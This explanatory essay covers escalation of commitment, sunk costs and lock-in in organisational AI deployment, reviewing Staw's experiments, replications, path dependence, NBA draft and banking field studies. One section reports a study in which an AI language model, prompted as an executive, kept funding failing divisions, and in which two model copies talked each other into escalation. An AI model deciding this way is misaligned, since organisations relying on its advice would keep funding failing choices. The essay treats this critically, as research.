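# How small early AI deployment decisions made on mistaken forecasts become locked in

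## How a small deployment decision can become hard to reverse

Companies and governments usually adopt artificial intelligence (AI) in small steps, such as a trial in one team, a cheap first contract or a new feature for some users. Each step rests on a forecast, written down or not, about what the system will save, how well it will work or how the people around it will behave. Some of these forecasts prove wrong, but the deployment often stays in place anyway. Psychologists and economists were studying why this happens long before AI systems were on sale, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

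In a hypothetical example, the licensing department of a mid-sized city buys an AI assistant to draft replies to routine letters because it forecasts that the assistant will halve the time each reply takes. Since the assistant reads every letter anyway, the staff soon let it sort the incoming post too. The IT team connects it to the case database. The legal department takes four months to approve the arrangement. Two clerks who knew the old filing codes retire, and the manager does not replace them. In the second year, an auditor finds that checking the drafts takes almost as long as writing the replies used to. The forecast was wrong and a competing product looks better, but a week without the assistant would bring the department to a halt, even though nobody ever decided to depend on it.

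### Three reasons for staying

The department may now keep its assistant for quite different reasons, and from outside they look the same.

An organisation may have good reason to expect that the next version of its AI system will need far less checking. *Justified persistence* means continuing after bad news because doing so still has a higher expected future value than stopping.

A department may be right to keep a system only because leaving it would cost so much. *Exit cost* is everything it would take, from today on, to stop using the system: replacement, retraining, re-approval, lost output and political damage. *Lock-in* occurs when exit cost exceeds the gain from leaving, so staying is better even though the first choice was wrong.

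The manager who championed an AI purchase may extend it to another team, partly to show that it was a good idea. *Escalation of commitment* means continuing or adding to a course of action after evidence that it is failing, beyond what its future prospects justify. Barry Staw studied this behaviour in a 1976 laboratory experiment. Kelly and Milkman's *Escalation of Commitment* reserves the term for cases where objective evidence shows that continuing is unwise, because further investment in a failing project is sometimes the best course. Reducing or ending commitment to a failing course of action is called *de-escalation*.

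A simple rule separates these cases. Let L be the future value of the best alternative, S the future value of staying, and X the exit cost, all counted from today. The department should leave when

L − S > X

| Reason for staying | How the values stand |
|---|---|
| Justified persistence | L − S is zero or less: the present system is still the best on offer |
| Lock-in | L − S is positive but smaller than X |
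| Escalation of commitment | L − S is larger than X, and the department stays or expands regardless |

Past spending, K, does not appear in the rule because it reduces both totals equally. Leaving brings L − X − K and staying brings S − K. K is a *sunk cost*: money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. Official appraisers also exclude sunk costs. Transport Scotland's *Reporting of Costs in the Financial Case* (2016) restricts economic appraisal to costs about which someone can still make a decision.

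People find it hard to disregard money already spent. In 1985 the psychologists Arkes and Blumer quoted a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start new plants before protesters noticed. The executive reckoned that once a million tons of steel and concrete were in the ground, nobody in their right mind would stop the work. Arkes and Blumer called such reasoning irrational, however compelling it seems. The steel can still be a legitimate reason to continue, because a half-built plant costs less to finish than a new one costs to build, which raises S. But past spending matters only through the useful things it left behind, and a failed project may have left very little.

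*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) goes further and argues that attention to sunk costs is often rational, because past spending carries information, reputation is at stake, or money and time are short. This objection looks weaker once the rule covers everything it should. Information from past work changes the estimate of S. Damage to a reputation belongs in X, as political cost. A short budget limits which alternatives can count towards L. All of these are facts about the future, and none of them is a reason to count K separately.

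A more practical weakness of the rule is that somebody has to supply the numbers. Kelly and Milkman describe how people who have committed to a choice notice and overweight the evidence that supports it. A manager who has made such a commitment can easily overestimate X and describe escalation as lock-in. Even real lock-in justifies only keeping the assistant, not giving it another task, which is a new decision that raises X again.

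### How exit cost grows while the error stays hidden

Suppose that, for each task the assistant performs, switching to a better product would save the department five weeks of staff time over the coming years. Moving each task takes two weeks. Every task exchanges data with every other, and reconnecting each pair takes another two weeks. With one task, switching saves five weeks and takes two. With three tasks, it saves fifteen weeks and takes twelve. With four, both figures are twenty. With five, switching saves twenty-five weeks but takes thirty, so the department is locked in, although the assistant is no worse at any single task than it was at the start.

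Real offices have fewer links than this, but the example shows why leaving becomes harder. The gain from leaving grows with the number of tasks, while the work of leaving grows with the number of connections between them. The fifth task alone adds ten weeks to that work. A proposal for the task would normally list the hours it saves but omit those ten weeks, since the work is needed only if the department decides to leave. Yet Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, suggest that the costs people expect to incur only if they stop a project may be crucial to their decision to recommit.

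Evidence that a forecast was wrong arrives slowly, and deployment can destroy it. To check whether the assistant halved the time per letter, the auditor needs to know how long letters took before. Once the experienced clerks have left and the whole department uses the assistant, the auditor has little to compare it with.

The forecast can be wrong in several ways. It can misjudge *benefits or savings*, as when the licensing department counted drafting time but forgot checking time, and so put S too high. It can also overestimate or underestimate *how capable or reliable AI will be*. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. An office that expects models to stay weak may sign a five-year contract for a narrow tool, then still be bound by it after general systems surpass the tool in one year. *Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models,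 face the same uncertainty. They have set *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. Their models may reach a threshold that once looked distant before the safeguards are ready.

People also misjudge *how long a measure will last*. A three-month trial can become the normal way of working, or a safeguard meant to last for years can be out of date in one. Finally, they misjudge *how suppliers or users will behave*. A supplier may raise its price or retire the model, and users may grow attached to a system that its owner meant to replace. Errors of this kind can remove the reasons for choosing a system even when it works exactly as promised.

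### Path dependence and the typewriter keyboard

Path dependence is a process in which early steps make later steps in the same direction more likely. For example, Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* describes how the railway engineer George Stephenson kept the track width he knew from coal tramways near Newcastle. Most engineers have since favoured a broader track, but more than half of the world's routes still use Stephenson's width, largely because new lines had to connect with old ones.

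The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies show *increasing returns*, meaning each adoption makes that technology more valuable to the next adopter, for instance because its makers learn from use.

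In the example Puffert gives, half the adopters prefer technology A and start with a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B. The other half prefer B, and their payoffs are reversed. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. While the two technologies have similar numbers of adoptions, all adopters follow their own preference and the lead drifts randomly. Once one technology leads by more than twenty adoptions, its extra payoff outweighs the 2-point preference, so everyone chooses it and its lead keeps growing. Arthur showed that, with an endless supply of adopters, one technology is certain to take the whole market, and that an observer who knew every preference and payoff still could not forecast which.

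Arthur also described a version without chance, in which all adopters have the same payoffs. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first adopter takes A because 10 is more than 4, and later adopters do the same because A's payoff has risen and B's has not. Nobody ever takes B, even though its payoff after ninety adoptions would be 31, compared with 19 for A. Each adopter chose correctly on the figures available at the time. After ninety adoptions of A, a small subsidy for B is useless, since it would have to close the gap between 19 and 4. In the licensing department, successive tasks correspond to Arthur's adopters, since each goes to the assistant because the earlier ones did.

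The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to the 1870s, when Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. By the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 such machines, and rival designs that avoided the problem were appearing. But when touch typing was introduced, its teachers adapted it to QWERTY from the start. Employers bought the machines typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Makers of other machines adopted QWERTY because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while retraining typists was expensive. An office that wants to stop using an AI assistant may face a similar problem. Replacing the software can be easy, and most of the difficulty can lie in retraining staff who have learned to work with the assistant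 and forgotten how to work without it.

David believed that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard, and cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the typing experiments and the history of early competition and found almost no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Puffert, who defends the idea of path dependence, reports that the studies they cite give Dvorak an advantage of two to six percent at most. This makes QWERTY a much weaker example of a costly mistake. It does not settle how QWERTY won, and Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about who taught typing.

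In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, people regret the choice and find it hard to change, but nobody could have known better when they made it. In the third, people failed to take a better, feasible option that someone knew about at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third as real inefficiency and think it is rare, because anyone who sees that an option is better can profit by steering people towards it. The option's owner could, for example, sell it below cost at first and recover the money later.

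Arthur and David doubted that foresight reliably prevents lock-in. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) held that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse, and David thought a system could win merely because buyers expected it to. The laboratory evidence goes against them. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 test in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for market participants sticking with an inferior product and found none. Whole markets may escape bad standards more easily than David feared, but a single department with no spare staff may find it harder to switch. An early discount from a supplier, which Liebowitz and Margolis regard as a remedy, may be what leads such a department into lock-in.

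Their classification also helps in judging blame. If the licensing department could not have known that checking would take so long, its first purchase was a reasonable choice that turned out badly. But it could have foreseen that connecting the database and losing the clerks would make it harder to abandon the system, so failing to plan for that was an avoidable mistake.

### Collingridge's dilemma

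In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a problem of timing. While a technology is young, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the motor car, which was easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have predicted what it would do to the air. Waiting for better knowledge doesn't solve the problem, because much of that knowledge comes from use. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. Those steps also make the technology harder to abandon.

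Collingridge advised giving up on prediction and making decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. Genus and Stirling add that he preferred many small units to a few very large ones, which is an argument for introducing AI in small steps, provided that the steps are separate. An organisation that gives five tasks to five tools that do not rely on each other can withdraw each tool separately, but if it runs all five tasks through one assistant, it has made one large commitment, even if it added the tasks one at a time.

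*Reversibility* is how far an organisation can undo a deployment with a known and acceptable amount of expense and effort. The organisation can help protect it by setting an *exit criterion* in advance, which is a measurable condition under which it must stop, reduce or review the deployment. The licensing department could have agreed at the start to review the assistant if checking took more than a third of the old drafting time.

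Such protection costs money, and Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. Someone who cannot predict a technology's effects cannot predict the cost of monitoring and correcting them either, and the mistakes may turn out to be too trivial to justify the expense. This objection is hard to answer for the car of 1908. But Croy also observes that with most technologies, people are somewhere between knowing nothing about the effects and learning about them too late, and an office buying software is well inside that range. Although the licensing department could not have known in its first month how good the assistant would become, it could have worked out what it would cost to keep two clerks in practice at the old procedure.

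## Laboratory experiments on escalation, from Staw in 1976 to AI models

Escalation of commitment and lock-in are hard to tell apart in a working office, but a laboratory task can separate them. The experimenter lets participants move money between options for free, shows everyone the same figures and randomly assigns who makes the first choice. If those who made the first choice still put more money into a failing option than newcomers do, exit costs cannot explain the difference.

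### Staw's two divisions

Barry Staw devised the standard escalation task for his 1976 experiment with 240 business students. Each student played a financial executive at a company whose profits were falling. The company had $10 million of extra research money for one of its two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Some students studied the past results of both divisions and chose one. The others learned that another executive had already chosen.

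The students then saw results for the next five years, which Staw also varied at random. Some saw the division with the extra money recover while the other kept losing money, and the rest saw the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions in any proportion. Staw measured how much went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

Students who had chosen a division themselves and then watched it fail gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups averaged between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Neither bad results nor personal responsibility had much effect alone, but together they raised the second investment by around $4 million. Staw concluded that the students were justifying themselves, spending more on a bad choice to prove it had been a good one.

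Giving a failing division $13 million out of $20 million could be reasonable, since a struggling division may need research money most. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) point out in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* that researchers usually cannot define the correct amount in such a task. They therefore treat people who had no part in the first choice as a roughly impartial standard, and count as escalation only the difference between that group's allocations and those of people who made the first choice.

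This standard also has a weakness. A student who picks Consumer Products presumably likes its prospects, and may still like them after five bad years, while a newcomer who inherits the division might well have picked the other one. Schultze and colleagues cite experiments from 2009 in which such preferences directly affected the second investment. So part of Staw's gap may come from students who sincerely favor the division they chose and see no reason to change their minds.

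### Theatre tickets, ski trips and an unfinished plane

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer studied past spending rather than responsibility. Most of their ten experiments were short questionnaires for students in Ohio and Oregon, but for one they sold real season tickets for the Ohio University Theater at the box office. They randomly charged each of the first 60 people who asked either the full $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7. They later left out six people who had bought as couples. Once people had their tickets, the price should not have affected how many plays they attended. But over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

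The evidence for this memorable result is thin. Each group had fewer than twenty people, and the differences between groups are significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-sided test. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 discount, which is odd if people respond to how much they have paid. If the effect is real, it wore off within about six months.

In another experiment, students imagined running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a similar plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last tenth of the budget anyway. In another version, the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed a $1 million plane of this kind. Only 10 of 60 agreed. Arkes and Blumer wondered whether those 60 had pictured a cheap, inferior plane, so they raised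 the proposed cost to $10 million for another group, and again 10 of 60 agreed.

This check does not fully separate the effect of sunk cost from that of a higher S. The first group could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, and neither of the other groups had such an offer. As with the half-built nuclear plant, students may have responded to the higher S as well as to the sunk cost. The higher S probably does not explain the whole difference, because the rival's better plane makes any version hard to sell.

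The ski-trip experiment was meant to be a purer test, but it has a bigger problem. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. To test whether it matters whose money is at stake, Arkes and Blumer later ran a version in which a radio station offered either trip as a prize, and 44 of 86 students still chose Michigan. Since about half chose the expensive trip even when it was free, sunk cost may have had little to do with the original result. Students may just have assumed that a $100 trip was better. Arkes and Blumer also put the original question to three more groups to see whether economics courses helped. About a third of each group chose Michigan, whether or not they had studied economics.

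Their printing-press experiment is the closest to buying software. Students imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offered them another press for $10,000 that was 50% faster than the one they had and cost about half as much to run. Among those who had bought trucks, 49 of 64 accepted, compared with 43 of 81 among those who had bought a press. Some of the press buyers who refused wrote that they already had a good, new, expensive one. An office that has just paid for an AI system could easily turn down a better one for the same reason.

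Arkes and Blumer thought that people behave this way because they do not want to seem wasteful. This idea has held up moderately well. *Revisiting the psychology of waste* (Zhu and Feldman, 2025) repeated three studies that Arkes published in 1996, and two of them replicated. In one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason.

Some later experiments had people make real choices instead of imagined ones. In Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell's *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (2020), participants worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for one that was plainly better. Most swapped, but 23% kept the original. People's tendency to value things more once they own them accounted for only about a third of the effect.

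Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, tested mental effort instead of money. Participants did arithmetic to advance imaginary projects, each with a stated chance of paying out. Some projects needed a second round of arithmetic. In both experiments, with 36 and 89 participants, people were more willing to work on a project they had already worked on than on an otherwise identical new one. When the next round was hard, they were also more likely to continue if the previous round had been hard. Selection may explain some of this, because participants faced a second decision only on projects they had already accepted.

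Bogdanov and colleagues distinguish *utilisation decisions*, in which people choose between things they already have, from *progress decisions*, in which they must invest more or lose what they have put in. They expected past effort to matter more in progress decisions, because stopping means getting nothing. The theatre tickets involve a utilisation decision, but most AI deployments call for progress decisions.

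### Four explanations and what they predict

Staw's own explanation is *self-justification*. People responsible for a failure invest more to show others, or themselves, that their decision was sound.

*Loss framing* comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses, in which each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that pain equals the square root of the loss in millions of dollars, so a manager who has lost $16 million on a project feels 4 units of pain. The manager can stake another $9 million on a rescue that would recover all $25 million if it worked. Stopping leaves the pain at 4, and a failed rescue raises it only to 5, so the rescue feels worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 20%. In money terms it is worthwhile only above 36%, because it costs $9 million to try for $25 million. Stopping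 also makes the loss certain, and people find certain losses especially painful.

Other researchers point to *nearness to completion*, where people continue a project because it is almost finished. Another explanation is *biased reading of evidence*, where people who made the first choice sincerely overestimate the project's prospects.

| Explanation | What should increase commitment | Should a newcomer with the same figures do the same? |
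|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Having made the failed choice oneself | No |
| Loss framing | A past loss that more spending might still recover | Only if the newcomer treats the loss as their own |
| Nearness to completion | Little work left to do | Yes |
| Biased reading of evidence | Ambiguous evidence about a choice one made oneself | No |

Staw's experiment cannot separate self-justification from loss framing, since both imply that the students who chose and failed will stand out. One of Arkes and Blumer's variations separates them better by having students judge the radar plane project at somebody else's company. Of these 58 students, 37 still wanted to finish the plane, compared with 41 of 48 when the students were cast as the company's president. When nobody had yet spent anything, only 2 of 37 wanted to start. Being in charge added something, but most of the effect remained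 among people with nothing to justify, who may have been influenced by the plane being nine-tenths built.

Two more recent preregistered experiments, reported in *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, point the same way. Participants were more likely to persist after putting in effort themselves, even when stopping wasted nothing. They were also more likely to persist after a partner had put in the effort, and when they believed the partner could see their decision. Neither self-justification nor dislike of waste easily explains all of these results. A new manager may therefore keep a predecessor's AI system out of respect for the team's work, even if the manager's own reputation doesn't depend on it.

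Schultze and colleagues tested biased reading of evidence directly in four experiments at the University of Göttingen. In three of them, people responsible for a failed investment searched for information no differently from anyone else. Earlier writers had generally believed that people who made a bad investment look for information that supports it. Schultze and colleagues traced this belief mostly to a single 1987 study by Conlon and Parks, whose materials they considered flawed. One of the three experiments repeated that study with many more participants, and the other two were improved versions of it.

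In the third and fourth experiments, participants who had made the failed choice did judge the information differently, giving more credit than newcomers did to information that favoured reinvesting. This partly explained why they invested more. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people can easily make their search look balanced by reading both sides, but may not notice how hard they are on the evidence they dislike. Auditors cannot solve this just by sending a manager more reports. The licensing manager from the earlier example might read every page about checking time and still decide that the measurements were unreliable. However, Schultze and colleagues cite experiments in which people escalated less once they had additional information that unambiguously showed failure.

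### The replications

By 2012, researchers had been studying escalation for more than 35 years and had proposed many causes. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) brought these together in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies to reduce the noise in small ones. A meta-analysis cannot recover experiments that researchers never published because they found no effect, so direct repetitions of Staw's experiment deserve at least as much attention.

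Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers described one such attempt in the Economics and Business Review (2021). They translated Staw's case into Polish and recruited 425 people through social media, personal contacts and a paid online panel. After they removed those who finished suspiciously fast or slowly, 365 remained, about 50% more than Staw had.

Participants gave somewhat more to the division they or their predecessor had funded when it had done well than when it had done badly (p = 0.018). Responsibility for the first choice had no detectable effect (p = 0.828), and neither did the combination of responsibility and failure that drove Staw's result (p = 0.704). Feedback accounted for 1.6% of the variation left over after the other effects, and responsibility for practically none. Białek and colleagues describe the effect of feedback as consistent with Staw's results, but Staw's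 students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division more after bad results than after good ones.

Białek and colleagues argue that most participants cared about the task, even though no real money was involved. Bored people, they reason, would have split the $20 million evenly, but only 11% did, and excluding them did not change the results. Neither skill with numbers nor willingness to question a first intuition predicted who would escalate, though there was little escalation in the sample to predict.

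Staw could still be right, because of two features of the experiment. Staw had the students who were responsible for the first choice write a short justification of it, and Białek and colleagues dropped this step because they thought it muddled the comparison. Writing the justification may be what commits people to their choice. The sample was also less decisive than its size suggests, because Staw's effect appeared in only one group out of four, and detecting such an effect takes more people than detecting a difference between two halves of a sample.

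The other replications gave less clear results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* page, part of a public record of replications, lists the Polish experiment as failed and a 2022 one by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt asked whether handing responsibility to someone else reduces escalation. In the first of their two experiments, they found no evidence of what they call "temporal stability". *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, a preregistered study published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in June 2025, found partial support for Staw's result on personal responsibility.

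Białek and colleagues also list older attempts with conflicting results. Researchers found escalation in simulated management decisions in 1994 but not in marketing decisions in 1993. In 2017, researchers found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. Research on sunk costs has also produced conflicting results. In a 2020 experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, participants honoured sunk costs in imaginary scenarios, then did the reverse when they faced an actual task.

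The evidence therefore supports only a weaker form of Staw's claim. Being responsible for a failed choice sometimes leads people to invest more in it, as it did in the Göttingen experiments, but the effect is unreliable and its size is uncertain. The broader claim that some people let past money or effort influence them has better support, since the effect also appears when they make real choices. Even then, only a minority may do so when it leaves them noticeably worse off, as with the 23% who kept the worse lottery. Support is weakest for the claim that people avoid looking at bad news. There is good evidence that they discount it after looking, but it comes mainly from one research group.

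The laboratory findings alone cannot show that managers who keep a disappointing AI system are escalating, but they are a reason not to leave the estimates of L, S and X entirely to the person who chose the system.

### A language model as the executive

Organisations have begun to let AI systems make or recommend such decisions. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave versions of Staw's task to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. They tested only the April 2025 version of OpenAI's o4-mini, running it 6,500 times across four studies.

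The first study repeated Staw's design in 2,000 runs. To make the model "responsible", the prompt stated that senior managers were watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgment. The model then divided the $20 million, and these were the average amounts for the division that had received the first investment:

| Who made the first choice | Division did badly | Division did well |
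|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model moved money away from failing divisions, and slightly more so when it had made the failed choice itself. This is the reverse of what Staw found, and a stronger response to results than the Polish participants showed.

In the second study, which had another 2,000 runs, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment alone. Barkett and colleagues report that it never supported reinvesting in a division that had done badly, which they count as further evidence that the model rarely escalates when it acts alone. But by their count, the model supported moving money away from a failing division in only 12.6% of cases and away from a successful one in 85.8%, so either its advice was poor or the labels do not mean what they appear to mean.

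The third study had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages before deciding, always after bad results. They escalated in 115 of 249 runs (46.2%) when one copy had the final say and the other only advised, and in 249 of 251 (99.2%) when the two were equals. If real, this difference is worrying for anyone who expects AI agents to correct each other, but the published figures are inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues give the average share for Consumer Products as 46.2% in one condition and 99.2% in the other, yet 48.7% overall, although the two conditions were almost equal in size. The first two numbers match the escalation rates exactly, so they may have been copied into the wrong column. The 99.2% escalation rate is best treated as tentative until someone repeats the study.

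The prompt in the fourth study described a finance executive under several pressures. The executive had championed one division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, feared losing the job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. That division was now in decline while another was gaining. Across 2,000 runs, the model gave the failing division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in more than 97% of runs.

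Barkett and colleagues compared this result only with an even split. They did not run the same prompt without the divorce, the fees or the options, so nobody can tell which of these mattered. The options also give the executive a selfish but forward-looking reason to support the division, whatever happened in the past. That would be a conflict of interest, which calls for different remedies from escalation. The two thousand runs are also weaker evidence than they look, because they show how consistently one model answers one prompt and are not comparable to answers from two thousand executives. The median allocation and the lower quartile were both 64.61%, so at least a quarter of the runs ended in exactly the same figure.

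They also don't show how an executive would behave. o4-mini had no career, marriage or savings to protect, and the fourth prompt reads like a story whose ending is easy to guess. The model may instead have given the textbook answer if it recognised a test of escalation. Staw's experiment is famous enough that it may have been in the training data, and Barkett and colleagues kept 1967 and 1972 as the dates of the two investments. So role-play cannot show how often officials defend a failing system, or whether a frontier developer would hesitate to withdraw a popular model. At most it can suggest hypotheses to test on people, for instance that two equals talk each other into a bad investment more easily than a boss and an adviser do.

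Students dividing imaginary money also differ greatly from officials, though they at least have reputations and know what it is like to waste something. Their task takes minutes and sets exit cost to zero. It is therefore well suited to isolating a bias, but judging how much that bias matters compared with contracts, retraining and politics requires studies of real organisations.

The model experiments are more directly useful to organisations that use AI agents to manage budgets or review suppliers. Barkett and colleagues found that the same model could respond sensibly in one setting and stick with a failing choice in another, so a test with a plain prompt may miss the problem. If the licensing department wants an agent to recommend whether to renew its contract for the assistant, it could first give the agent the same figures many times, sometimes adding that the agent had recommended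 the purchase, and check whether the advice changes.

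## Field studies: bank loans, basketball players, software projects and a nuclear plant

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns good and bad decisions at random, and abandoning a decision usually involves some loss. To find escalation in the records of real organisations, researchers need a substitute for Staw's comparison between people who made the first choice and people who inherited it. They have looked for one in banks, company takeovers, sports teams and software departments.

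### Bank managers and their predecessors' loans

When a borrower seems unlikely to repay, a bank sets aside money, called a *provision*, to cover the loss. Later it may write the loan off. Both steps leave room for judgement and amount to admitting that somebody lent badly. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that turnover among senior executives predicted both provisions and write-offs. New managers seemed more willing to give up on loans their predecessors had made.

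Staw and colleagues checked whether the pattern arose because bad loans got executives fired, and found that provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover.

The economists Camerer and Weber (1998) raise a harder objection in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*. Like Staw's students, a banker may sincerely believe in an earlier choice, while a successor starts with no such opinion. Or the successor may be the biased one, since losses recorded in the first few months look like the predecessor's fault and any later recovery makes the successor look good. To tell who valued the loans correctly, one would have to know how much the borrowers eventually repaid.

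Camerer and Weber raise the same objection to two smaller bodies of evidence. Supervisors rate employees they hired differently from other employees, and entrepreneurs who founded a business put more into it than those who bought one. Founders, for example, may just believe in their businesses more.

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) avoids the problem by studying takeovers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. Suppose a company agrees to pay 10 million shares, each worth $50. If a rising stock market then lifts the buyer's share price by 10% before the deal closes, the price of the takeover goes from $500 million to $550 million. The buyer cannot back out, and the extra $50 million does not reflect any new opinion of the business it is buying.

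Such accidents affect whether the buyer later sells the business, though they should not. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of these cost changes reduced later sales of acquired businesses by 8 to 9%. A rising market might also make the acquired business more valuable, which would be a good reason to keep it. But Knowledge @ Wharton's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions*, which describes the study's 558 acquisitions from 1980 to 2016, reports no such effect on later sales when the deal fixed the price in dollars, so that the market could change what the business was worth but not what the buyer paid. The effect was concentrated in the years when the chief executive who had made the acquisition was still in office. This is better evidence that personal responsibility matters than the replications of Staw's experiment have produced, though an 8 to 9% change leaves most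 decisions unchanged.

### Draft picks and playing time

Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. A team that uses an early pick on a player gives up the others it could have chosen and usually pays a higher salary. Once the season starts, these are sunk costs, so the coach should field whoever plays best.

Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, tested whether coaches do this, using players from the first two rounds of the 1980 to 1986 drafts. Players drafted earlier spent more minutes on court, even after allowing for the previous season's performance, injuries, trades and the team's record. Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, report this effect as 22.8 extra minutes in a player's second season, and 13.8 in the fifth, for each place earlier in the draft. Between the first pick and the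 twenty-ninth, the gap is about 638 minutes in the second season, when few players get more than 3,000.

Camerer and Weber found this surprising because salaries are known in advance and anyone can see how a player performed last night, which should leave little room for wishful thinking. They expected the effect to vanish under better controls, and collected data on 229 players drafted from 1986 to 1991 to test this. Using Staw and Hoang's method, they got nearly the same result. They then controlled for the quality of each player's substitutes, because weak teams choose early and have fewer good players to put on instead. They also controlled for an expert's pre-draft ranking of the players and for whether the team had picked the player in the first round, since first-round contracts were often guaranteed. With these controls, the effect still appeared in the early seasons.

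Draft position might still reflect talent that last year's statistics miss. Camerer and Weber therefore first predicted ten measures of each player's performance from past performance, draft position and the other controls, then checked whether draft position added minutes beyond what the predicted performance justified. It did, but the effect was about half as large. It fell from 14 minutes per place in the second season to 2 in the fifth, and was statistically significant only in the second and third seasons.

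Even the remaining half may not be escalation in the psychological sense. Camerer and Weber note that teams could be slow to revise a sincere high opinion of a player. The team that drafts a player is also likely to be the one that overrated him most. Slow learning loses games just as pride does, but replacing the coach may not fix it.

Leeds and colleagues ran a sharper test on 409 players drafted between 1995 and 2005, when first-round picks received guaranteed three-year contracts and second-round picks usually did not. The last player chosen in the first round and the first chosen in the second should be about equally good, but teams committed far more money to the first-round pick. If that money influenced coaches, playing time would jump at the boundary between rounds. Leeds and colleagues found no jump in favour of first-round players, and the few significant differences favoured second-round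 players.

They overstate this result when they call it strong support for the view that sunk costs do not matter. Their method detects only a sudden change at the boundary, and would miss a commitment that fades gradually from one pick to the next, as in Staw and Hoang's estimates. They also left out players who never reached 500 minutes in any of their first five seasons, so they could not test whether teams keep first-round players who perform poorly when they would have dropped anyone else. Their result is still evidence against guaranteed money as the cause. In contrast, the University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) describes a study in which the better paid of two equally good players got slightly more playing time. But a salary, like a draft position, partly reflects what a team expects of a player.

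Escalation in basketball seems to be small and to fade within a few seasons, though that is still a long time for a mistake to last when everyone can see it.

### Software projects that auditors would have stopped

Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, estimated that 30 to 40% of all information-system projects escalate. They surveyed American information-systems auditors, who monitor software projects but whose careers seldom depend on them. A project counted as escalating if it was in trouble and kept receiving resources even though the auditor thought the organisation should have stopped or redirected it.

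The estimate comes from 361 auditors who had at least three years' experience and had worked on at least five projects. On average, they said that 1.92 of their last five projects had escalated, or 38%. They gave 30% for all the projects they had ever worked on and 38% for the industry as a whole. Keil and colleagues stress how well these figures agree, but the same people supplied all three, so the agreement is evidence of consistency more than accuracy. The figures may be too high if organisations send auditors mainly to troubled projects, or too low if only well-run organisations employ such auditors.

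The definition is also broader than the usual one because it includes projects whose problems were known to someone in the organisation but not to the person in charge. Keil and colleagues describe a *mum effect*, in which staff hide bad news from their superiors, and a *deaf effect*, in which superiors hear it and ignore it. Only the deaf effect fits the idea of a manager who continues despite the evidence.

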